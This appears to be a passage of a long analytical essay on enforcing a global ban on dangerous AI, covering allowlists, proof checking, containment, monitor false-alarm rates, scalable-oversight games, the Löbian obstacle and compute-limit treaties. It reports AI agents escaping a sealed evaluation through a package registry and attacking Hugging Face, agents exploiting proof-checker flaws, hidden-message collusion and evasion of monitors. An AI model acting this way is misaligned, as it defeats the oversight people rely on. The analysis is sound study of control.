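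The enforcer would have to apply the same rule to all software. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs a crude list would reject by checking every possible machine of a very simple kind. The list admitted only machines that contained no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that never run. It never admitted a dangerous machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. For a rule against leaking a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These percentages can't be applied to real software, because the machines are so simple and a cleverer list would accept more of the safe ones. But they show how quickly a simple rule can start to reject most harmless programs as the programs get more complicated.

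A longer rulebook doesn't remove the problem. For every reliable rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it and misbehaves if it finds any. A reliable rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never misbehaves. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar result by a different method, showing that any fixed checker that never errs has a level of complexity above which it can't certify systems even if they comply.

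In practice, an allowlist for ordinary computers would probably forbid far more than these theorems require. People constantly write small programs for one office, one experiment or one evening's use, and nobody would review most of them. Many approved programs also run other programs. A web browser runs the code in each page, and a Python interpreter runs whatever its user types. The problem is greater with software for running AI models, because the same approved program will run a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on which file of numbers it loads. The enforcer would have to ban these tools or check everything people feed into them.

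### Limits on time and memory

The halting problem depends on programs that may run forever. If the enforcer stops every program after a fixed number of steps, it can find out whether a program does harm within that limit by running it in isolation for that many steps. Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run small programs, uses such a limit and charges users for each step.

This check takes about as long as running the program, and Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster. The proof reuses the contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict if it gets one before the time limit. In a simulation with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them. The checker that ran the whole program was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. An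 enforcer that required certainty might therefore need about as much compute as all the people it monitors.

A limit on memory has a similar weakness. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But one megabit, far less than a phone holds, gives 2^1,000,000 states. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing for something like 2^80 steps instead. That is still about 10^24 steps, the number of operations in the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

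Melo and colleagues want builders to use only AI systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer. One could in principle test it on every possible input, but there are about 10^301 possible inputs of just 125 characters. They prefer to check each answer as the network produces it and replace any bad answer with a harmless one. This requires a judge that can recognise a bad answer, and they admit that defining this judge is the main difficulty.

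The guarantee also fails when the network runs in a loop. An AI agent is typically a model that a program calls repeatedly until the model signals that the task is done, and nothing ensures that this ever happens. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. As they acknowledge, halting doesn't make an agent safe, but a computer could in principle determine whether an agent that always halts is safe.

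### Making the builder supply a proof

The enforcer could instead require the builder to prove that a program obeys some rule. With *proof-carrying code*, the program comes with a mathematical proof of this, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Checking is mechanical and usually fast, even though finding a proof may take years.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* how a finite proof can cover a program that might run forever. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, that no step can break, and that rules out the accident. In the software for a lift, for example, the invariant might be that the doors are shut whenever the motor is on. If this is true at the start and every instruction preserves it, the lift can never move with its doors open, however long the program runs.

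Kang and Kim list four things that can go wrong with such a proof. The program that checks proofs may have a flaw, the underlying logic may contain a contradiction, the formal rule may fail to capture what people mean by safety, and the real system may differ from the one in the proof. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several flaws of the first kind, which could make it accept an invalid proof. AI systems had helped find them, and an OpenAI agent had turned one flaw into two separate ways of proving a falsehood. If builders have AI this capable, the enforcer must expect some of them to look for flaws in its proof checker instead of making their programs safe.

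The most ambitious version of the idea for AI is *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines this as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that world model. The world model has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification. That may be feasible for a train signal, but it is much harder for an AI that talks to millions of people.

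Current work is more modest. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of the software around an AI agent without examining the AI itself. The proof assumes that the AI may attempt any action the software lets it express, and shows that the software blocks every attempt that breaks a stated policy, so it holds even if the AI is hostile. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework, and believe this was the first proof of its kind. The proof covers only what passes through the framework, and the framework would not block a harmful answer that the policy permits.

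Yudkowsky's Sysop is the extreme case of this approach, since every physical act would have to pass through it. Real systems often have another way out. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents in a sealed environment that it had tested and validated. Kang and Kim describe how the agents left through the package registry, which supplied software and was the only component with internet access, and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An enforcer that relies on containment has to find every such path on every computer it lets people use.

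### A billion jobs a day

If certainty is impractical, the enforcer can use a checker that is sometimes wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people deal with unsolvable problems this way in practice, and that the error rate could be very small, though never zero. We already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. But even a very accurate checker works poorly when dangerous programs are extremely rare.

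Suppose people run a billion computing jobs a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous jobs while raising a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 dangerous jobs and flags about a million harmless ones, so about one alarm in 100,000 is genuine. If an inspector needed an hour for each alarm, the enforcer would need 125,000 inspectors working eight hours every day, nearly all of them investigating innocent people. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a hundred million harmless jobs.

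The enforcer could run further checks on the flagged jobs and stop only those that fail every time. If each check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the results would be as follows:

| Checks a job must fail | False alarms a day | Dangerous jobs caught a day | One dangerous job missed every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 10 days |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9.8 | 5 days |
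| 3 | 1 | 9.7 | 3.4 days |

Three checks let a dangerous job through about twice a week. If one such job is enough for a catastrophe, the reduction in false alarms isn't worth the risk. That reduction is also probably smaller than it seems, because the checks are unlikely to make mistakes independently. If the first checker mistakes a security company's test of its own network for an attack, the second and third probably will too.

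The 99% figure is also doubtful, because it is based on treating dangerous jobs as a random sample. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% of which broke a rule. Running each program for only eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the violations among the longest programs, but running them for 128 steps missed none. The impossible cases rarely came up by chance. Someone who wants to evade the enforcer can produce them on purpose, or keep altering his program until his own copy of the checker clears it. He could also split one dangerous job into thousands of small ones that look harmless separately. Accuracy on accidental violations is therefore weak evidence of accuracy against an opponent. A more intelligent monitor would be harder to fool, but it would itself be a powerful AI.

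### Programs and data that the monitor cannot read

People can make a program harder to check by *obfuscation*, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is difficult to understand. A list of known dangerous programs is then of limited use, because no checker can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Alfonseca and colleagues include this among the problems that are undecidable by Rice's theorem. Trained AI models are hard to read even when nobody has obfuscated them, because they consist of billions of numbers whose purpose even their developers mostly can't explain.

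*Fully homomorphic encryption* hides the data as well. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the data before working on it, and a monitor inside the machine could read it then. With fully homomorphic encryption, a customer encrypts the data and sends it to somebody else's computer, which calculates on the encrypted version and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. The computer's owner can't read the data, and neither can a monitor on that computer.

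Computing under this encryption still takes far more memory and time than ordinary computing. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) explains that the computer must replace simple arithmetic with operations on large polynomials whose coefficients run to thousands of bits. *Rosemary* (2026) puts the extra memory at 1,000 to 100,000 times the normal amount. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters, normally needs about 16 gigabytes, but under this encryption it can need about 112 terabytes, or 7,000 times as much. One encrypted evaluation of the model took 1,651.9 seconds (about 28 minutes) on a system called THOR. THEMIS, the newer system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), is 4.51 times faster and takes about six minutes.

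With this much overhead, hardly anyone could hide the training of a large model this way, and an attempt would take so much hardware that an inspector might notice it without reading any data. But the overhead is falling, and engineers are designing special chips for this kind of encryption. The enforcer could ban encrypted computing or demand the keys. Hospitals and banks would then lose this way of keeping patients' and customers' records private on rented computers, and the enforcer would hold all of those records.

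### What counts as dangerous

All of these methods assume that the enforcer knows what to look for. Alfonseca and colleagues give their programs an explicit operation that harms humans. Pérez-Acle also uses a forbidden operation, and notes that it is a specified event, not a model of harm. Real programs contain no instruction labelled as harmful. They send messages, move files and print text, and whether any of this hurts someone depends on what happens next.

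The same code can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A program that opens valves does no damage in a simulator, but it could cause an explosion in a chemical plant. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the thief who wants to exploit them, and the two may type the same request. Even an enforcer that understood the code perfectly could not tell these cases apart without also knowing who is running the program, what it is connected to and what the person intends to do with the result. Any of these could change after the program had passed its check.

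An enforcer could avoid some of this difficulty by forbidding a broad category, such as all programs that train large models. Such a rule would be easier to apply, and some regulators already go by the amount of compute instead of judging content. But it would forbid models that predict the weather along with models that design pathogens, unless someone with the authority to grant exceptions could tell them apart.

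## How the ban applies to its own enforcer and to every AI it permits

An enforcer intelligent enough to judge everyone's programs may itself be the kind of AI that the ban forbids, because a system that can stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI already has much of the power needed to take control from humans. The ban also covers any new version that replaces the enforcer, any other AI that people add to enforce the ban, and any permitted AI that could build a dangerous one.

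A government could exempt the enforcer by law, as it exempts the police from laws against carrying guns. The exemption would settle who may run the enforcer, but people would still need a reason to think the enforcer is safe.

### Whether the enforcer must be a superintelligence

In a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong about what might follow the creation of a Friendly AI, one member hoped that humanity would eventually take responsibility for its own future, even if it kept a powerful AI specifically to prevent unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky thought this reasonable and went further, writing that a secure operating system for matter, an idea close to his earlier Sysop, need not be a powerful optimisation process (a system that searches very widely for ways to reach its goals). After all, an ordinary operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory without being cleverer than the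 people who wrote them.

The programmer Wei Dai found this far from obvious. People in such a future might be superintelligent, and some might want to simulate beings who suffer. The operating system would have to work out what counts as such a simulation and detect every attempt, even when superintelligent people tried to hide it. Wei Dai asked how it could do that without being superintelligent too. Yudkowsky conceded that it would need enough intelligence to detect these simulations, or the intention to build them, however well they were disguised.

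It is unclear how much intelligence the enforcer needs. A sniffer dog can find drugs hidden by a far cleverer smuggler because it can smell what the smuggler can't. But a smuggler who knows about the dog can try to mask the smell, and a superintelligent one would presumably find a better way to hide the drugs.

Wei Dai's question also assumes that superintelligent people already exist. If a ban takes effect before then and never fails, the enforcer has to outwit only humans and the weaker AIs they are allowed to use, which it might do without being superintelligent. But a single missed project could produce an opponent that the enforcer wasn't built to handle.

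In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, raised a different objection, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. This contradicts Goertzel's fourth premise, that a Nanny is significantly easier to build. His own list of goals partly supports the objection. The Nanny has to avoid whatever a strong majority of humans would oppose, so it has to predict their opinion of actions they have never heard of. Its inhibition against changing its own goals also has to survive every improvement to its code. Someone who could program both reliably might already have solved most of the problems of Friendly AI, in which case building a Nanny first would save little time.

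Turchin proposes using narrow AI. Software that only sorts surveillance data has no broad goals that could be wrong, so most of the problem passes to the people who run it. However, he doubts that a world government could rely on narrow AI indefinitely. It might fail to foresee new risks without more advanced AI, but using that AI would bring back the control problem. He also worries that the AI Police could fail to monitor its own centre, as overcentralised systems often do. The laboratory that develops it could then be the least supervised in the world.

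### How well weaker AIs oversee stronger ones

Turchin's plan depends on a less capable system monitoring people who may have a more capable one. Research on *scalable oversight* studies how weaker supervisors, human or machine, can control more capable AIs. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by having language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to keep control and another, Houdini, tries to escape it.

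They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general rating, from a public website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played Guard and Houdini in each game. The team expected general ability to help only within a certain range, because below some minimum a player can't play at all, and above some maximum extra intelligence makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern, and the team then studied four games meant to resemble real oversight.

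| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

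The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Wargames, more capable AIs were no better at escaping, possibly because all the models used similar strategies. But the escaping AI started with such a large advantage that a weak monitor still usually lost.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the enforcer's task of inspecting programs. Stronger models did better as attackers mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models. This is mildly good news for inspectors, though the backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to humans.

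If one overseer is too weak, a chain of them might do better. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps.

Suppose the target AI is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. Suppose the game also gives the Guard a 400-point advantage when both players are equally capable. With a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. With two steps, the players are evenly matched each time, so the Guard has a 25% chance of winning both. With four steps, the Guard has a 76% chance of winning each and a 33%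 chance of winning all four. With more steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game gave the Guard no advantage, a single step would be best and would succeed only about 1% of the time.

Nesting can therefore help a great deal, but in this simple case only when the task favours the overseer. A company supervising its own AI can look for such tasks and restrict the AI to them. An enforcer has less control, because the person evading it chooses where and how to hide.

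The experiments are an early attempt to quantify the problem. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that the steps are independent. Their models deceived because a prompt told them to, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for a governing AI, but they give little reason to assume that a much weaker monitor would usually win.

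Later work improves on parts of this. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) had a stronger model revise its answers after a weak model criticised them. The criticism improved the stronger model's performance, even though a user or model giving such feedback may not know the full solution. But the stronger model was cooperating, and an AI with something to hide might ignore the criticism or learn from it how to hide better. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds formal guarantees for agents that act over many steps. It uses conformal methods, which set a cautious threshold from earlier cases to keep the rate of mistakes below a chosen level. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, and an opponent would try to make them differ.

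*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers are applying some related control techniques to agents as they run. These techniques are designed to work even if the model tries to subvert them. Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that they make it safe to deploy a powerful AI that may be hostile.

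### When permitted AIs can build others

In the 2013 exchange, Yudkowsky also suggested a way to avoid monitoring agents after they start. If someone could verify an agent's goals and its competence at modifying itself, it might be safe to let "zillions" of such agents run at root level, with unrestricted access to the machine. He added that this would depend on how small the chance of failure was.

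Another participant pointed out that the verification would also have to cover any agents that these agents created. Each agent would become the Friendly AI for its own resources. An agent proven never to run unrestricted agents might not need the full "conscience" of a Friendly AI to evaluate its actions, but anything approaching human complexity would. The participant first wrote that this conscience would "interfere" when necessary, then withdrew the word because the agent would want to satisfy the Friendly AI's goals along with its own.

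For example, suppose a shipping company uses a permitted AI to design a better program for planning routes, and the AI finds that the best planner would be a general-purpose agent. If nobody is watching, the AI must recognise that this agent might be dangerous and either refuse to build it or build the same rule into it. The ban would then depend on every permitted agent enforcing it correctly, rather than on a single enforcer.

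Yudkowsky didn't say how small the failure probability had to be. The arithmetic is the same as for the aggressor among many AIs. If *N* agents each fail independently with probability *q*, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the total risk is close to *Nq* as long as *Nq* is small. With 10^10 agents, a little more than one for every person alive, *q* must be no more than about 10^−12, or one in a trillion, to keep the total below 1%. US safety policy aims to keep a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage below 10^−4 a year. If the one-in-a-trillion limit covered a single year of operation, it would be a hundred million times stricter than the reactor limit.

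Testing could hardly establish this. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a trillion trials, a tester needs about three trillion representative trials without a failure. Some of the conditions that matter may arise only after the agents have changed the world. The builder would instead need a proof or some other general argument, and the chance of a mistake in that argument would probably be much greater than one in a trillion.

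The calculation changes if agents share the same flaws. If each of the 10^10 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the failures are independent, about 10,000 will fail, and a catastrophe is practically certain if one failure is enough to cause it. If agents can fail only because of a flaw in their shared design, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all fail, and otherwise none does. For the same individual risk, a shared design makes it much less likely that any agent fails, but if one does, no sound agents are left to contain the failed ones.

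If the sound agents could contain a few thousand failures, it would be safer to give the agents different designs, since a flaw in one would not affect the others. If a single failure would destroy everyone, it would be safer to use one design and check it extremely carefully. The total risk would then be at least the chance that the checkers had approved a bad design. If that chance were 2%, making individual failures rarer could not bring the total below 2%.

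Using several kinds of AI doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine language models acting as monitors had similar shortfalls, and it detected no link between those shortfalls and the models' general capability.

Further generations make the requirement stricter. After a hundred generations of 10^10 agents each, 10^12 agents will have existed, and each can have at most about a 10^−14 probability of failing. If the population instead doubles with each of ten new generations, the limit is about 5 × 10^−16. Flaws can also pass from one generation to the next. An agent slightly too willing to approve risky designs may approve successors that are even more willing, without any single step looking like a failure.

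*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automating AI research could narrow the gap if the AIs helped people understand and control the work, or widen it if the work came to need more oversight than people could provide. An organisation that could provide enough oversight may still skip some to save money or time. So if permitted AIs build other AIs, the enforcer has to find out whether anyone is actually checking the results.

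### Why an enforcer has trouble approving its successor

An enforcer might need to replace itself even if nobody else built anything. Its hardware wears out, and people keep finding methods that make dangerous AI easier to create. An old version may fall behind, so it designs a better one and has to decide whether to hand over its powers. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a mathematical obstacle to this decision, which they called the Löbian obstacle after the mathematician Martin Löb.

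They considered an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but thinks faster. The first AI can't check each of the successor's future actions, because if it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be more intelligent. Instead, it has to argue in general terms that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

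The difficulty is in accepting that whatever the successor proves is true. Because both use the same axioms, the parent would have to accept this about its own proofs too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, a proof system cannot show that its proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth unless it can already prove that statement.

To see why, let *T* be the parent's system of axioms and rules, and let φ be any statement, such as "releasing this AI is safe". Assume that *T* includes the principle of trust, "if *T* can prove φ, then φ is true". In any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself:

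L = "If T can prove L, then φ is true."

The parent, using only *T*, can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose that *T* can prove *L*.
2. Then *T* can also prove that it can prove *L*, because it can check the proof.
3. By combining these, *T* can prove φ.
4. By the principle of trust, φ is true.
5. So if *T* can prove *L*, then φ is true. But that is *L* itself, so the parent has just proved *L*.
6. Since the parent has proved *L*, it knows that *T* can prove *L*. Together with *L*, this proves φ.

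If the parent AI trusted its own proofs about every statement, it could prove that any action was safe, even a disastrous one, without examining the AI it was about to release. An AI that relies on proofs must therefore either refuse to trust a successor that reasons as it does, or accept a principle that makes its proofs worthless.

The parent could still check each of the successor's proofs as it appeared. This would be safe, but the successor could then act only as fast as its parent could check. The parent could also give the successor a weaker set of axioms, because a stronger system can be used to prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Each successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before, and after finitely many generations a system could no longer trust a successor in this way. This would happen even if the parent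 had an infinite hierarchy of systems to choose from, since mathematicians have shown that every such descent ends after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around the problem. In the first, each system trusts the next as long as a certain condition holds. The AI can verify the condition for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers at once, which blocks Löb's argument. But the AI ends up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the second, an unknown number goes down by one with each generation, and the AI trusts its successor as long as the number is above zero. Outsiders know that the number can be as large as they like, but the AI never learns what it is. Neither method was a serious candidate for how a real AI should think, but they showed that trust needn't weaken with each generation.

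### Later answers to the obstacle

Other researchers have tried giving the AI less power or less confidence. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original then only has to judge the successor's particular conclusions, not approve in advance everything it might do. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean making part of its code impossible to rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something and need strong evidence for what they believe. Löb's theorem can't be derived in their logic. However, such an agent is confident only in particular beliefs it has good reasons for, and an enforcer that approves a successor needs something closer to general confidence.

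An AI could also avoid this problem by relying on high confidence in its successor instead of a proof, since Löb's theorem applies to proofs. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system could plausibly trust itself if it makes estimates and revises them when it sees new arguments, though the paper doesn't prove this.

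In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) obtained some initial positive results. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, for every situation it might meet. The theorem assumes that a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the one with self-modification. The researchers acknowledge that this result is not very satisfying, because no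 real agent could choose its entire future behaviour in one calculation. The agent in the theorem also never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict.

For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they first had to assume that its separate decisions were already well coordinated. They call the resulting faith in its own decisions "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to try other assumptions. They also say that such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this kind would only show that the agent keeps its properties, which for an enforcer could include a badly chosen goal.

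### Accepting successors by tests

Developers of self-improving programs mostly avoid the Löbian obstacle by using tests instead of proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber originally proposed the Gödel machine as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reviews more recent programs that judge their changes by results. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on a set of software repair tasks from 20% to 50% by editing its own code. An enforcer could choose successors in the same way, but a higher score on repairs wouldn't show that the successor would still enforce the ban. The enforcer would have to test for that too, and a successor that didn't intend to enforce the ban might recognise the tests.

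A program that tries enough changes will eventually accept a useless one by luck, even if each test is fairly strict. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) therefore limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides this error budget among all the tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even an endless series of changes can stay within such a budget if each is allowed half the risk of the one before. With a total of 1%, the first change may carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25% and the tenth about 0.001%.

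The stricter tests needn't take much more computation. Suppose a checker makes random mistakes but is right at least two times in three on every case. If it runs *N* times independently and the majority answer is used, the chance of a wrong decision is at most e^(−N/18). Halving this bound takes about 12 or 13 more runs, and about 500 runs bring it to one in a trillion. On these assumptions, even the failure probability required of 10^10 agents looks attainable.

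But the assumption that mistakes are random is very strong. If the checker has a blind spot, it will miss the same flaw on all 500 runs, and the majority result will be wrong even though every run agrees. A successor designed to deceive its predecessor would aim for such a blind spot. The tests also measure only the goal somebody specified. *Statistical Gödel Machines* explicitly acknowledges this kind of limit, and its short demonstration doesn't establish how often the method would err over a long series of changes.

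### Ways to stop the regress

An enforcer could control access to the means of doing harm, as the Sysop would, instead of detecting dangerous AIs. This assumes that every harmful act must go through the enforcer, and that the enforcer can recognise it as harmful. Wei Dai's example of a simulation of suffering beings is hard for this approach because the simulation needs only computation, which people are allowed to use. An AI that builds another AI also needs only computation until the new one acts. The enforcer could ration computing power, but the safe amount would fall as methods improved. If people may talk to a restricted AI, it can also ask them to do what it can't do itself.

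Another way is to keep a small part of the enforcer fixed while the rest improves. The fixed part might check whether each proposed action complies with the rules and block any that doesn't. It never has to approve its own replacement, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues for a similar division between people and machines in programming. According to the paper, people may be unable to judge every change that a more capable AI makes, but they can still judge the decisions and contracts that software checks the changes against, because these are short, stable and far fewer. The paper is about software projects, whose owners can say what they want a program to do. To enforce the whole ban, the fixed part would need an equally short and stable account of which AIs are dangerous, and nobody has one. It would also have to run on hardware that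 nobody could tamper with, and the rest of the enforcer would have to be unable to bypass it.

Several enforcers could also check one another, so that a flaw or change of goals in one wouldn't be enough to defeat enforcement. If three enforcers each miss 1% of violations independently, all three miss only one in a million. But if one violation in a thousand exploits a flaw that all three share, they miss at least one in a thousand, and a fourth enforcer with the same flaw would miss those violations too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends running a checker on a different model from the one it checks. It cites experiments in which language models recognised their own outputs and rated them more favourably than those of other models. In other experiments it cites, AI agents colluded through messages hidden from an overseer. Using different models reduces both risks but doesn't rule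 out collusion.

Mutual checking also works best when the enforcers are about equally capable. If one moves well ahead, the others have to oversee an AI stronger than they are. Turchin thought a balance between two AIs belonging to rival superpowers would be much less effective than a single Nanny, because each side might rush to build a superintelligence and gain a lasting advantage. Each additional enforcer is also another powerful AI that could go wrong.

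A time limit reduces the number of occasions on which trust could fail. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If each round of oversight has a probability *p* of permanently losing control and rounds occur at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of keeping control has fallen to one half is

t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a 1% risk each round, the chance of losing control at some point reaches 50% after about 69 rounds. Suppose Goertzel's Nanny lasted its full 200 years and upgraded itself once a year, with a 0.1% risk each time. The chance of losing control at some point would be about 18%. If it upgraded only once every ten years at the same risk, the chance would be about 2%. But rarer upgrades might each be larger and therefore harder to check.

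The time limit assumes that people can survive without the enforcer when the time is up, and that it will step down. When Goertzel's Nanny hands over control, a weaker system must approve a stronger one, and nobody can reverse the decision afterwards. The delay helps if people use it to learn how to judge a stronger system.

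## Limiting the ban to large-scale computing by international agreement

Humans can enforce a ban without an AI if the job is to find large collections of chips and monitor how people use them. As long as building a dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips, human institutions can regulate those chips and ignore other computers. They don't have to judge every program, and no powerful AI has to approve its own successor. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty based on this approach in November 2025, with fifteen articles and proposed values for the main limits.

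### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that hardware, unlike software, can't be copied for almost nothing, moved easily across borders or changed in an instant. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million. They would draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. A project of that size needs a building, a power supply and a staff, all of which are hard to hide.

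New chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most current AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories to their buyers. Some of the same factories make phone chips, but inspectors could easily tell these from AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, though, so production may not stay this concentrated.

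Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting training compute instead, because anyone who knows the chips and the running time can estimate the FLOP.

### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty would not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute to the treaty's technical body. The run could use only methods on an allowlist, a rule that would apply to a small number of large projects rather than to everybody's software. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also make exceptions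 to the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Developers had already exceeded this upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because methods would probably improve before any treaty took effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since its limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

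The rule against keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would let large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs. The limit equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers, so it would affect very few households.

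The number 16 is still a guess. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related draft published alongside Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It uses the same figure but notes that this is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

### How the limits fit together

The limit on chips is meant to stop people from secretly breaking the limit on training. Suppose somebody owns 16 H100s, each able to perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24.

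Scher and colleagues make the less reassuring assumption that the owner trains with less precise numbers, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, and runs them at 50% of their maximum speed. The same cluster then needs 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. The table applies these assumptions to clusters of other sizes and adds a column for 10^26 FLOP.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
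|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 3,200 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

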